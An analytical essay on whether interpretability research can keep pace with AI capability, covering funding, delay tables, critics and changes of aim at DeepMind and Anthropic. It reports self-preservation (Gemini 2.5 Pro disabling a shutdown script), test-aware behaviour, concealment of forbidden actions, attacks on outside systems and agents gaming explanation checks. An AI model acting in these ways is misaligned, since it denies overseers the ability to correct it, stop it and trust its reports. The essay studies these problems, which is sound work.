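Some people who want more safety research think interpretability already gets more than its share. Staffing estimates partly support this view. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 10 to 50 full-time equivalents for mild optimisation, which tries to build AI that settles for good enough results, and 5 to 20 for the study of strange behaviour in language models. Both are below the figures for monitoring concepts. But these are small specialities, and the survey gives no headcount for the everyday work of training models to behave well,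 for which it names "most of the industry" as the funder.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the research guide for its $40 million call for proposals, offers similarly mixed evidence. At least seven of its 21 research areas involve looking inside models or designing them to be more readable, but only one of the seven, practical applications of such techniques, has the star that marks the funder's favourites. Other starred topics include tests of whether people can keep control of untrustworthy models and experiments on models that fake good behaviour.

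The guide also warns that proposals on more transparent architectures would have to meet a high standard. Since Cammarata later made an image network more readable in this way, the topic is worth revisiting.

A more radical objection is that interpretability does harm. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* predicts that it will reveal enough about models to make them dangerously capable before it reveals enough to make them safe, and so calls it mostly harmful to fund. If that is right, interpretability is overfunded in the third sense, however small its budget.

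The risk that interpretability will advance capability is real, since engineers can use the same understanding to remove a fault or to make a model stronger. It also matters in Gan's model, where committing computing to safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability. So far, though, most progress in AI seems to have come from more computing, more data and reinforcement learning, with little help from understanding circuits. The objection would become much stronger if a company used interpretability to make a large jump in capability.

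### When an explanation is not needed

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that explanation deserves so much attention. In *Against Interpretability* (2019), she argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that making algorithms interpretable is usually a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. She thinks people who treat opacity as the problem overlook other ways to reach those goals.

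The Vienna bank's lending system shows the strength of this argument. To check whether it penalises applicants for their nationality, the bank can run thousands of applications through it twice, changing only the nationality, and compare the scores. This is much cheaper than tracing circuits and gives a more reliable answer. If the bank finds a gap, it can refuse to use the system without learning which neurons produced the gap. In cases like this, calls for more research into mechanisms could even give the bank an excuse to put off a test it could run today.

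Krishnan's argument depends on being able to check directly whether the goal has been met. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that criteria such as safety, unlike accuracy, often can't be fully quantified. The bank can test for discrimination by nationality because it knows what that would look like, but a developer worried that a model has some hidden aim doesn't know which prompts would reveal it.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even when the developer knows what to look for. If a model fails at random once in every million uses, n independent tests will all pass with probability (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Those tests must also resemble real use. If the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done to some extent, passing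 three million tests may be weak evidence of how it will behave with customers. In that case, looking inside the model is worth paying for, even with methods that find only part of what is there.

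## How far explanation trails capability

People who say that explanation lags years behind capability seldom say how they measured the gap, and there are at least three ways to do it. First-study delay is the time from a model's release to the first published study of its internals. Mechanism delay is the time from an ability's appearance to a tested account of how a model does it. Coverage at release is the share of a new model's behaviour that its developer can explain on release day. First-study delay gives the lag claim little support, at least inside Anthropic, while the other two measures give it considerably more.

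### First studies

| Model | Release | What researchers studied | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The circuit for choosing an indirect object | November 2022 | 3 years 9 months |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | A dictionary of features from one layer | May 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | November 2024 | Circuits behind selected prompts | March 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
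| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Whether suspicion of a test improved its behaviour | September 2025 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | What lay behind apparent deception | November 2025 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organisations | Features active while early versions covered up forbidden actions | April 2026 | None |

*Interpretability in the Wild* (November 2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, explained how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that together detect which name occurs twice, steer attention away from it and copy the other one. By then GPT-3, with about 1,400 times as many weights, was more than two years old, and ChatGPT came out later that month.

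Less than three years later, Anthropic published findings about Sonnet 4.5's internals on the day it released the model. It needed those findings by then because they affected how far it could trust the model's good test results.

The delay has shortened, but the table exaggerates the drop from nearly four years to zero because it compares different kinds of study. Tracing a circuit takes much more work than running a steering experiment. If any study of internals counts, GPT-2's delay was only about four months, since Vig and Belinkov described its attention patterns in June 2019. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 used directions and features but did not trace a circuit, so its delay was longer than zero by the standard of the GPT-2 study.

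Measuring the lag from a model's release also makes developers look faster than they are, because their staff can examine the model for weeks or months before anyone else sees it. Outsiders can start only if the weights are open, in which case they can start on the day of release. Cammarata reports that neurons in models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of weights, look about as readable as those in Qwen3-32B.

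Research on a model usually continues after the first study. Anthropic's research index dates the main circuit studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku to March 2025, but Anthropic did not explain why the model chose wrong answers when users announced bad intentions until its update that November. Haiku 3.5 was a year old by then, and customers could already use Haiku 4.5. It may therefore be more useful to measure the lag in model generations than in months. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and by December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2. A study of Fable 5 that took as long as the first Haiku work would have described a model that customers were about to replace.

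### From an ability to its mechanism

Mechanism delay is harder to measure, because abilities tend to appear gradually and researchers explain them piece by piece. These are rough figures for some of the better-understood cases.

| Ability | Early clear case | Tested mechanism | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2, February 2019 | Attention heads that suppress the repeated name, November 2022 | 3 years 9 months |
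| Picking up a pattern from the prompt | GPT-3, May 2020 | Heads that find an earlier match and copy what followed it, March 2022 | 1 year 10 months |
| Adding two-digit numbers | GPT-3, May 2020 | Two parallel processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Refusing harmful requests | ChatGPT, November 2022 | A direction in the activations, June 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
| Backtracking while reasoning | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | A signal for when to backtrack, late 2025 | Just over a year |

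Several of these mechanisms explain only part of the behaviour, so they understate the lag. The copying heads explain only the simplest kind of learning from a prompt, and the evidence that they cause it was strongest in small models. The refusal direction shows where a model represents the decision to refuse but not how it recognises harm. The addition example overstates the lag, because researchers had been publishing partial accounts of arithmetic in other models since 2023.

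Work on backtracking shows how much researchers can learn without tracing a circuit. In a project described by Google DeepMind, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. They had both models predict the reasoning model's text and looked for tokens where the predictions differed. Large differences were rare, and the main ones fell at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". The base model was decent at backtracking once it was given the "Wait".

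This suggested that the model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to decide when the base model should backtrack, which they triggered by steering. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is good evidence for the account, though the rest of the performance remains unexplained.

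The shorter delays for newer abilities in the table don't show that mechanism delay is shrinking. Backtracking appeared in September 2024, so any explanation published by December 2026 had to come within 27 months. A delay as long as the 58 months for addition could not yet have shown up. The table also leaves out every ability that nobody has explained. Those delays are still growing, so averaging only the explained abilities makes the lag look shorter than it is.

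The missing cases include much of what people now use models for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that most existing techniques struggled with behaviour that involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. An agent that spends a day fixing software makes thousands of choices, each depending on the text it has written and what its tools returned. Researchers can study one of those choices, much as they studied one prompt about Dallas, but they have no explanation of how the model keeps a long task on course that is comparable to the one for indirect objects.

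### How much of a new model anyone can explain

No developer publishes how much of a model it can explain at release, and the available figures measure other things. Circuit tracing worked on about a quarter of the prompts tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers had chosen those prompts. Although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, Anthropic's dictionary of the model, which had room for 34 million features, contained features for only about 60% of them.

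Cammarata's figures for readable neurons show the fastest improvement. In 2023, Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got zero, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata now thinks only 2–4% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B remain a mystery. But understanding most of a model's neurons doesn't mean understanding most of its behaviour.

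Coverage may be impossible to calculate exactly, because nobody has a full list of what a model can do. testingthewaters quotes a 2021 Anthropic paper's observation that developers and users were still discovering a model's capabilities years after its training. A developer could get a rough estimate by picking 1,000 real conversations at random, having researchers explain one feature of each reply, and counting how many explanations correctly predicted what happened when someone changed the prompt or the activations. The estimate would depend on which features the researchers chose and how strict the test was, but it would include ordinary conversations, which audits tend to skip.

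The share of a model's behaviours that researchers can explain can fall even as the number they can explain rises. Suppose they can explain 100 of one model's 1,000 behaviours and 300 of its successor's 10,000. The number has tripled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 3%. A pattern like this could be why researchers report rapid progress while outsiders feel they understand less every year.

### Amodei's deadline

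The best-known promise to close the gap came in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Amodei hoped researchers could eventually give a model something like a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of faults, and thought the field was on course to do so in five to ten years. But he worried that this might be too late, since AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

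That goal is less ambitious than it sounds in that it requires detecting problems, not explaining them. A probe that reliably flagged deception would count even if nobody knew how the model decided to deceive. But detecting "most" problems presupposes some idea of how many there are, which makes the goal harder. Anthropic could plant 100 faults in test models and count how many its methods find, but accidental faults may be harder to detect than planted ones.

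With about a year left to meet the 2027 goal, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's audits have found things it would have missed by reading replies, and the Jacobian lens makes some checks easy enough to repeat. But the researchers who developed circuit tracing thought the method was very likely to miss the computation that matters for safety. By September 2026, Amodei was arguing that companies should slow frontier development. That would give explanation more time to catch up, and someone confident of meeting the 2027 goal would have less reason to want it.

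### Sarkar's case for losing the race

Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explanation is probably in such a race and may never win it, but that this matters less than people think.

The main reason for the forecast is that people can absorb only so much before an explanation stops helping them. Explanations therefore can't grow along with models, and have to leave out more as models get larger. If the limit is 200 words, each word has to stand for 7.5 million weights in the largest GPT-2, and for five billion in a model with a trillion.

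Sarkar thinks complete access to a model's internals isn't enough to explain it. Physicists know the equations that govern three bodies in orbit but can't solve them in general, and they can describe how water flows without tracking its molecules. Similarly, a model's weights may be insufficient for an explanation and at the wrong level of detail for one.

Training data is no easier to take in. Sarkar calculated that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to finish GPT-3's training text. At that rate, the three trillion tokens of the open Dolma corpus would take them about 24 years.

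These are good arguments against explaining a whole model, but most people want one answer explained, and most of the weights have little to do with it. The 200 words only have to cover the steps that made the difference. The number of those steps does seem to grow with model size. According to inneratom-ai, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 20 times as many neurons for each token as the smallest. But many of those neurons may do related jobs that a reader could understand as a group. People can also search 24 years of text for a phrase without reading it all.

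Some evidence also suggests that the individual parts of a model don't get harder to read as it grows. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car. But this was an image network, and the larger versions still had more parts to read, so the result weakens the compression argument without refuting it.

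Sarkar argues that useful models have often come before their explanations, and that some have been useful despite being wrong. Astronomers predicted the movements of the planets for centuries using a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Most technology does low-stakes work, and studies of recommendation and search tools found that people rarely wanted explanations from them. Explanations also cost money. Sarkar expected customers to prefer a cheaper or better model to a more explainable one, and Anthropic's sales since then fit that prediction.

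People also explain their actions without knowing anything about their neurons. An employee who says that the bus was cancelled has explained being late. Sarkar concludes from this that a good explanation answers a particular question, usually why one thing happened and not another, and that users may need better ways to say which contrast they have in mind. The loan applicant who asks what income would have been enough is specifying such a contrast.

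The argument works well for film recommendations but less well for agents that act without supervision, and Sarkar noted as early as 2022 that companies would use the same general model for both trivial and risky tasks. The astronomy comparison is also less reassuring than it seems. Planets move the same way whatever theory astronomers hold, so a wrong theory that fits past observations will keep working for a long time. But a language model encounters new situations every day, and it may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

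### The warning from Horvitz and West

In 2026, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that AI is advancing fast enough to outpace people's understanding of how it works, and that the opportunity to understand it is shrinking (TechRadar, *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*). AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and they are getting better at modelling people, including their fears, uncertainty and need to belong.

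Researchers know much more about how language models work internally than they did in 2022, so human understanding of AI is probably not shrinking in absolute terms. It is more plausible that people understand a shrinking share of AI, as in the fall in coverage from 10% to 3%.

AI designing AI matters more, because it threatens explanations that people can still give today. If AI agents write the training examples, adjust the scoring and pick the filters, a developer's staff may have to investigate those decisions as outsiders would. Explanation would then lag on the origin and policy questions as well as the mechanism question, unless the agents keep records that people can follow.

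### Two teams change their aim

The teams best placed to close the gap have since adopted less ambitious goals. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would work on problems more directly related to the safe development of highly capable AI. A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change.

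DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, gave disappointment as one reason. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately they reproduced activations. In hindsight, it learned little from those scores about whether the method was useful, and far more from trying it on tasks such as detecting harmful intent. The team also listed obstacles that it saw no clear way round:

- Features may overlap across layers as well as within them.
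- Models increasingly work over many turns, with tools and random choices of token, which makes their behaviour much more complicated.
- Autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing.
- Networks repair themselves when researchers disable a part, which muddies the results of interventions.

The other reason was that models now do things worth investigating, such as noticing when they are being tested and resisting shutdown, and researchers can make progress on understanding these behaviors without fully explaining the network. The team wants each project to aim at a concrete task that would show whether it had worked, and to try simple methods before complicated ones. It emphasizes work that would be useful if AI comparable to human intelligence arrived within two to five years.

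In one investigation, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down partway through. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

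That explanation did not require access to the model's activations. It identified a cause and predicted the effect of removing it, which is enough to tell a confused model from one that is trying to survive. How the network weighed the two instructions remains unknown. The method also depended on a chain of thought that revealed the conflict, and newer models' chains of thought give readers less information.

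Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of mechanisms, by breaking a network into parts and describing how they interact. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because reading a model's text is becoming less reliable, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. DeepMind's team counts reading the chain of thought among the simple methods to try first, while Anthropic's worries that it will catch fewer problems as models improve.

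Another reason is that models have caused trouble, such as attacking outside computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to work out what a model was responding to when it acted and explain it to the public. Anthropic disclosed the first such attacks at the end of July 2026. By September it had published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. The lag can therefore be just weeks when a question is narrow and a company badly wants it answered.

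Neither team has dropped basic research. Anthropic's team still studies how models think and how training carries over to new situations, and DeepMind's team regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Nanda sounded more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Wiblin reported that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

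### What the critics answered

Google DeepMind's post drew conflicting replies. One researcher objected that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for having an impact. Newton and Darwin, the researcher argued, could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI. A longstanding sceptic of the field thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years and blamed a culture of deference to a few admired researchers.

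A later essay, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects more specifically that the new approach compares the results of looking inside a model, which is laborious, with those of easier methods that don't require it. It predicts that the projects that survive will be those that scored well, whether or not they taught anyone how models work. One example is tools that put a model's activations into words. Nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence, so the tools do badly as explanations. They are also poor monitors because they may report thoughts the model never had.

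This seems right about the incentive, though DeepMind's team anticipated part of it. The team accepts tasks that test understanding, such as finding a planted goal or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. These tasks reward someone who has the right explanation, but not knowledge that has no use yet. A general account of how networks compute would probably have to begin as such knowledge.

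Cammarata's essay instead raises the possibility that DeepMind's team gave up too early. If most neurons are readable, overlapping features are less of an obstacle, and researchers may be able to do without autoencoders and their errors. Self-repair, tools and long tasks would be as troublesome as before. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the idea during talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire.

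The changes of aim support the claim that explanation lags behind capability, since people with full access to leading models and large budgets concluded that complete explanations were out of reach for now. They also make the lag harder to interpret. If the strongest teams stop looking for complete explanations, the continued lack of them will be weaker evidence that they are hard to find, because part of the lag will result from the teams' priorities.

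### Agents that explain models

Human time is the main constraint on tracing circuits, so AI agents are an obvious remedy, and they already do some of this work. In July 2025 Anthropic had an agent investigate the hidden-goal model from its auditing contest. A single run found the goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Cammarata wants large numbers of agents to test explanations of a network's neurons and circuits by running experiments on them.

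Agents would probably reduce mechanism delay, because much of the work is forming a guess, changing something and looking at the result. They are weaker at judging what a result means. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, struggled to tell which of several similar features had caused an answer, though more capable models may do better.

Agents that speed up explanation may not close the gap, because they also speed up model development. Suppose an explanation takes six months and a company releases a model every three, so each explanation arrives two models late. If agents double the speed of both, an explanation takes three months and a new model comes out every six weeks, so explanations still arrive two models late. For explanation to catch up, agents would have to speed it up more than they speed up capability research. They could, because explanation relies so heavily on human labour, but capability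 research has scores that an agent can use to check whether it is succeeding.

*Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes another use of AI, in which the model teaches people about itself through conversation. It would work out what the person already understands and help them form a better picture of how it behaves. Doing this would require modelling the person well, which is the ability that worries Horvitz and West. The paper accepts that conversation may be a good way to learn unfamiliar concepts from a cooperative model but is a poor way to investigate one that may be deceptive.

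### When people cannot check the explanation

If agents produce explanations faster than people can read them, somebody or something has to decide which ones to believe. In mathematics, a simple program can verify each step of a formal proof, no matter who wrote it. Explanations of neural networks have no equivalent check, so they have to be tested by experiment, and a wrong explanation can pass some of the tests.

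Suppose agents write 1,000 explanations, of which 200 are right, and an automatic test passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 190 right and 80 wrong, so 70% of the accepted explanations are correct. Now suppose the developer trains the agents to pass the test, and they learn to write wrong explanations that pass 40% of the time. The test then accepts 190 right and 320 wrong, and only 37% are correct. The number of accepted explanations has almost doubled, so a manager watching that number would think the lag was shrinking.

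Repeating experiments with new agents helps catch accidental mistakes, but it helps less if all the agents come from the same model and share its blind spots. The problem is worse if a model with an aim of its own helps to explain itself or its successor. Sarkar imagined in 2022 that an advanced model might come to favour explanations that help to keep it running. Nobody has shown that a current model does this, but a developer that relied on such a model for its explanations might have no independent way to notice.

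People who can't follow a whole explanation can still keep some control by checking its predictions. An agent might submit a 300-page account of why a model refuses harmless questions. Someone who has read none of it can write 50 new questions containing "blow up", ask the agent to predict which ones the model will refuse, and only then run the model. The agent's predictions should have to be more accurate than a simple guess based on the wording. This test is quick because each question takes seconds and a refusal is easy to recognise. It would be far harder to test an explanation of how a model behaves over a week of unsupervised work, or of what it would do in a situation the checker had not imagined.
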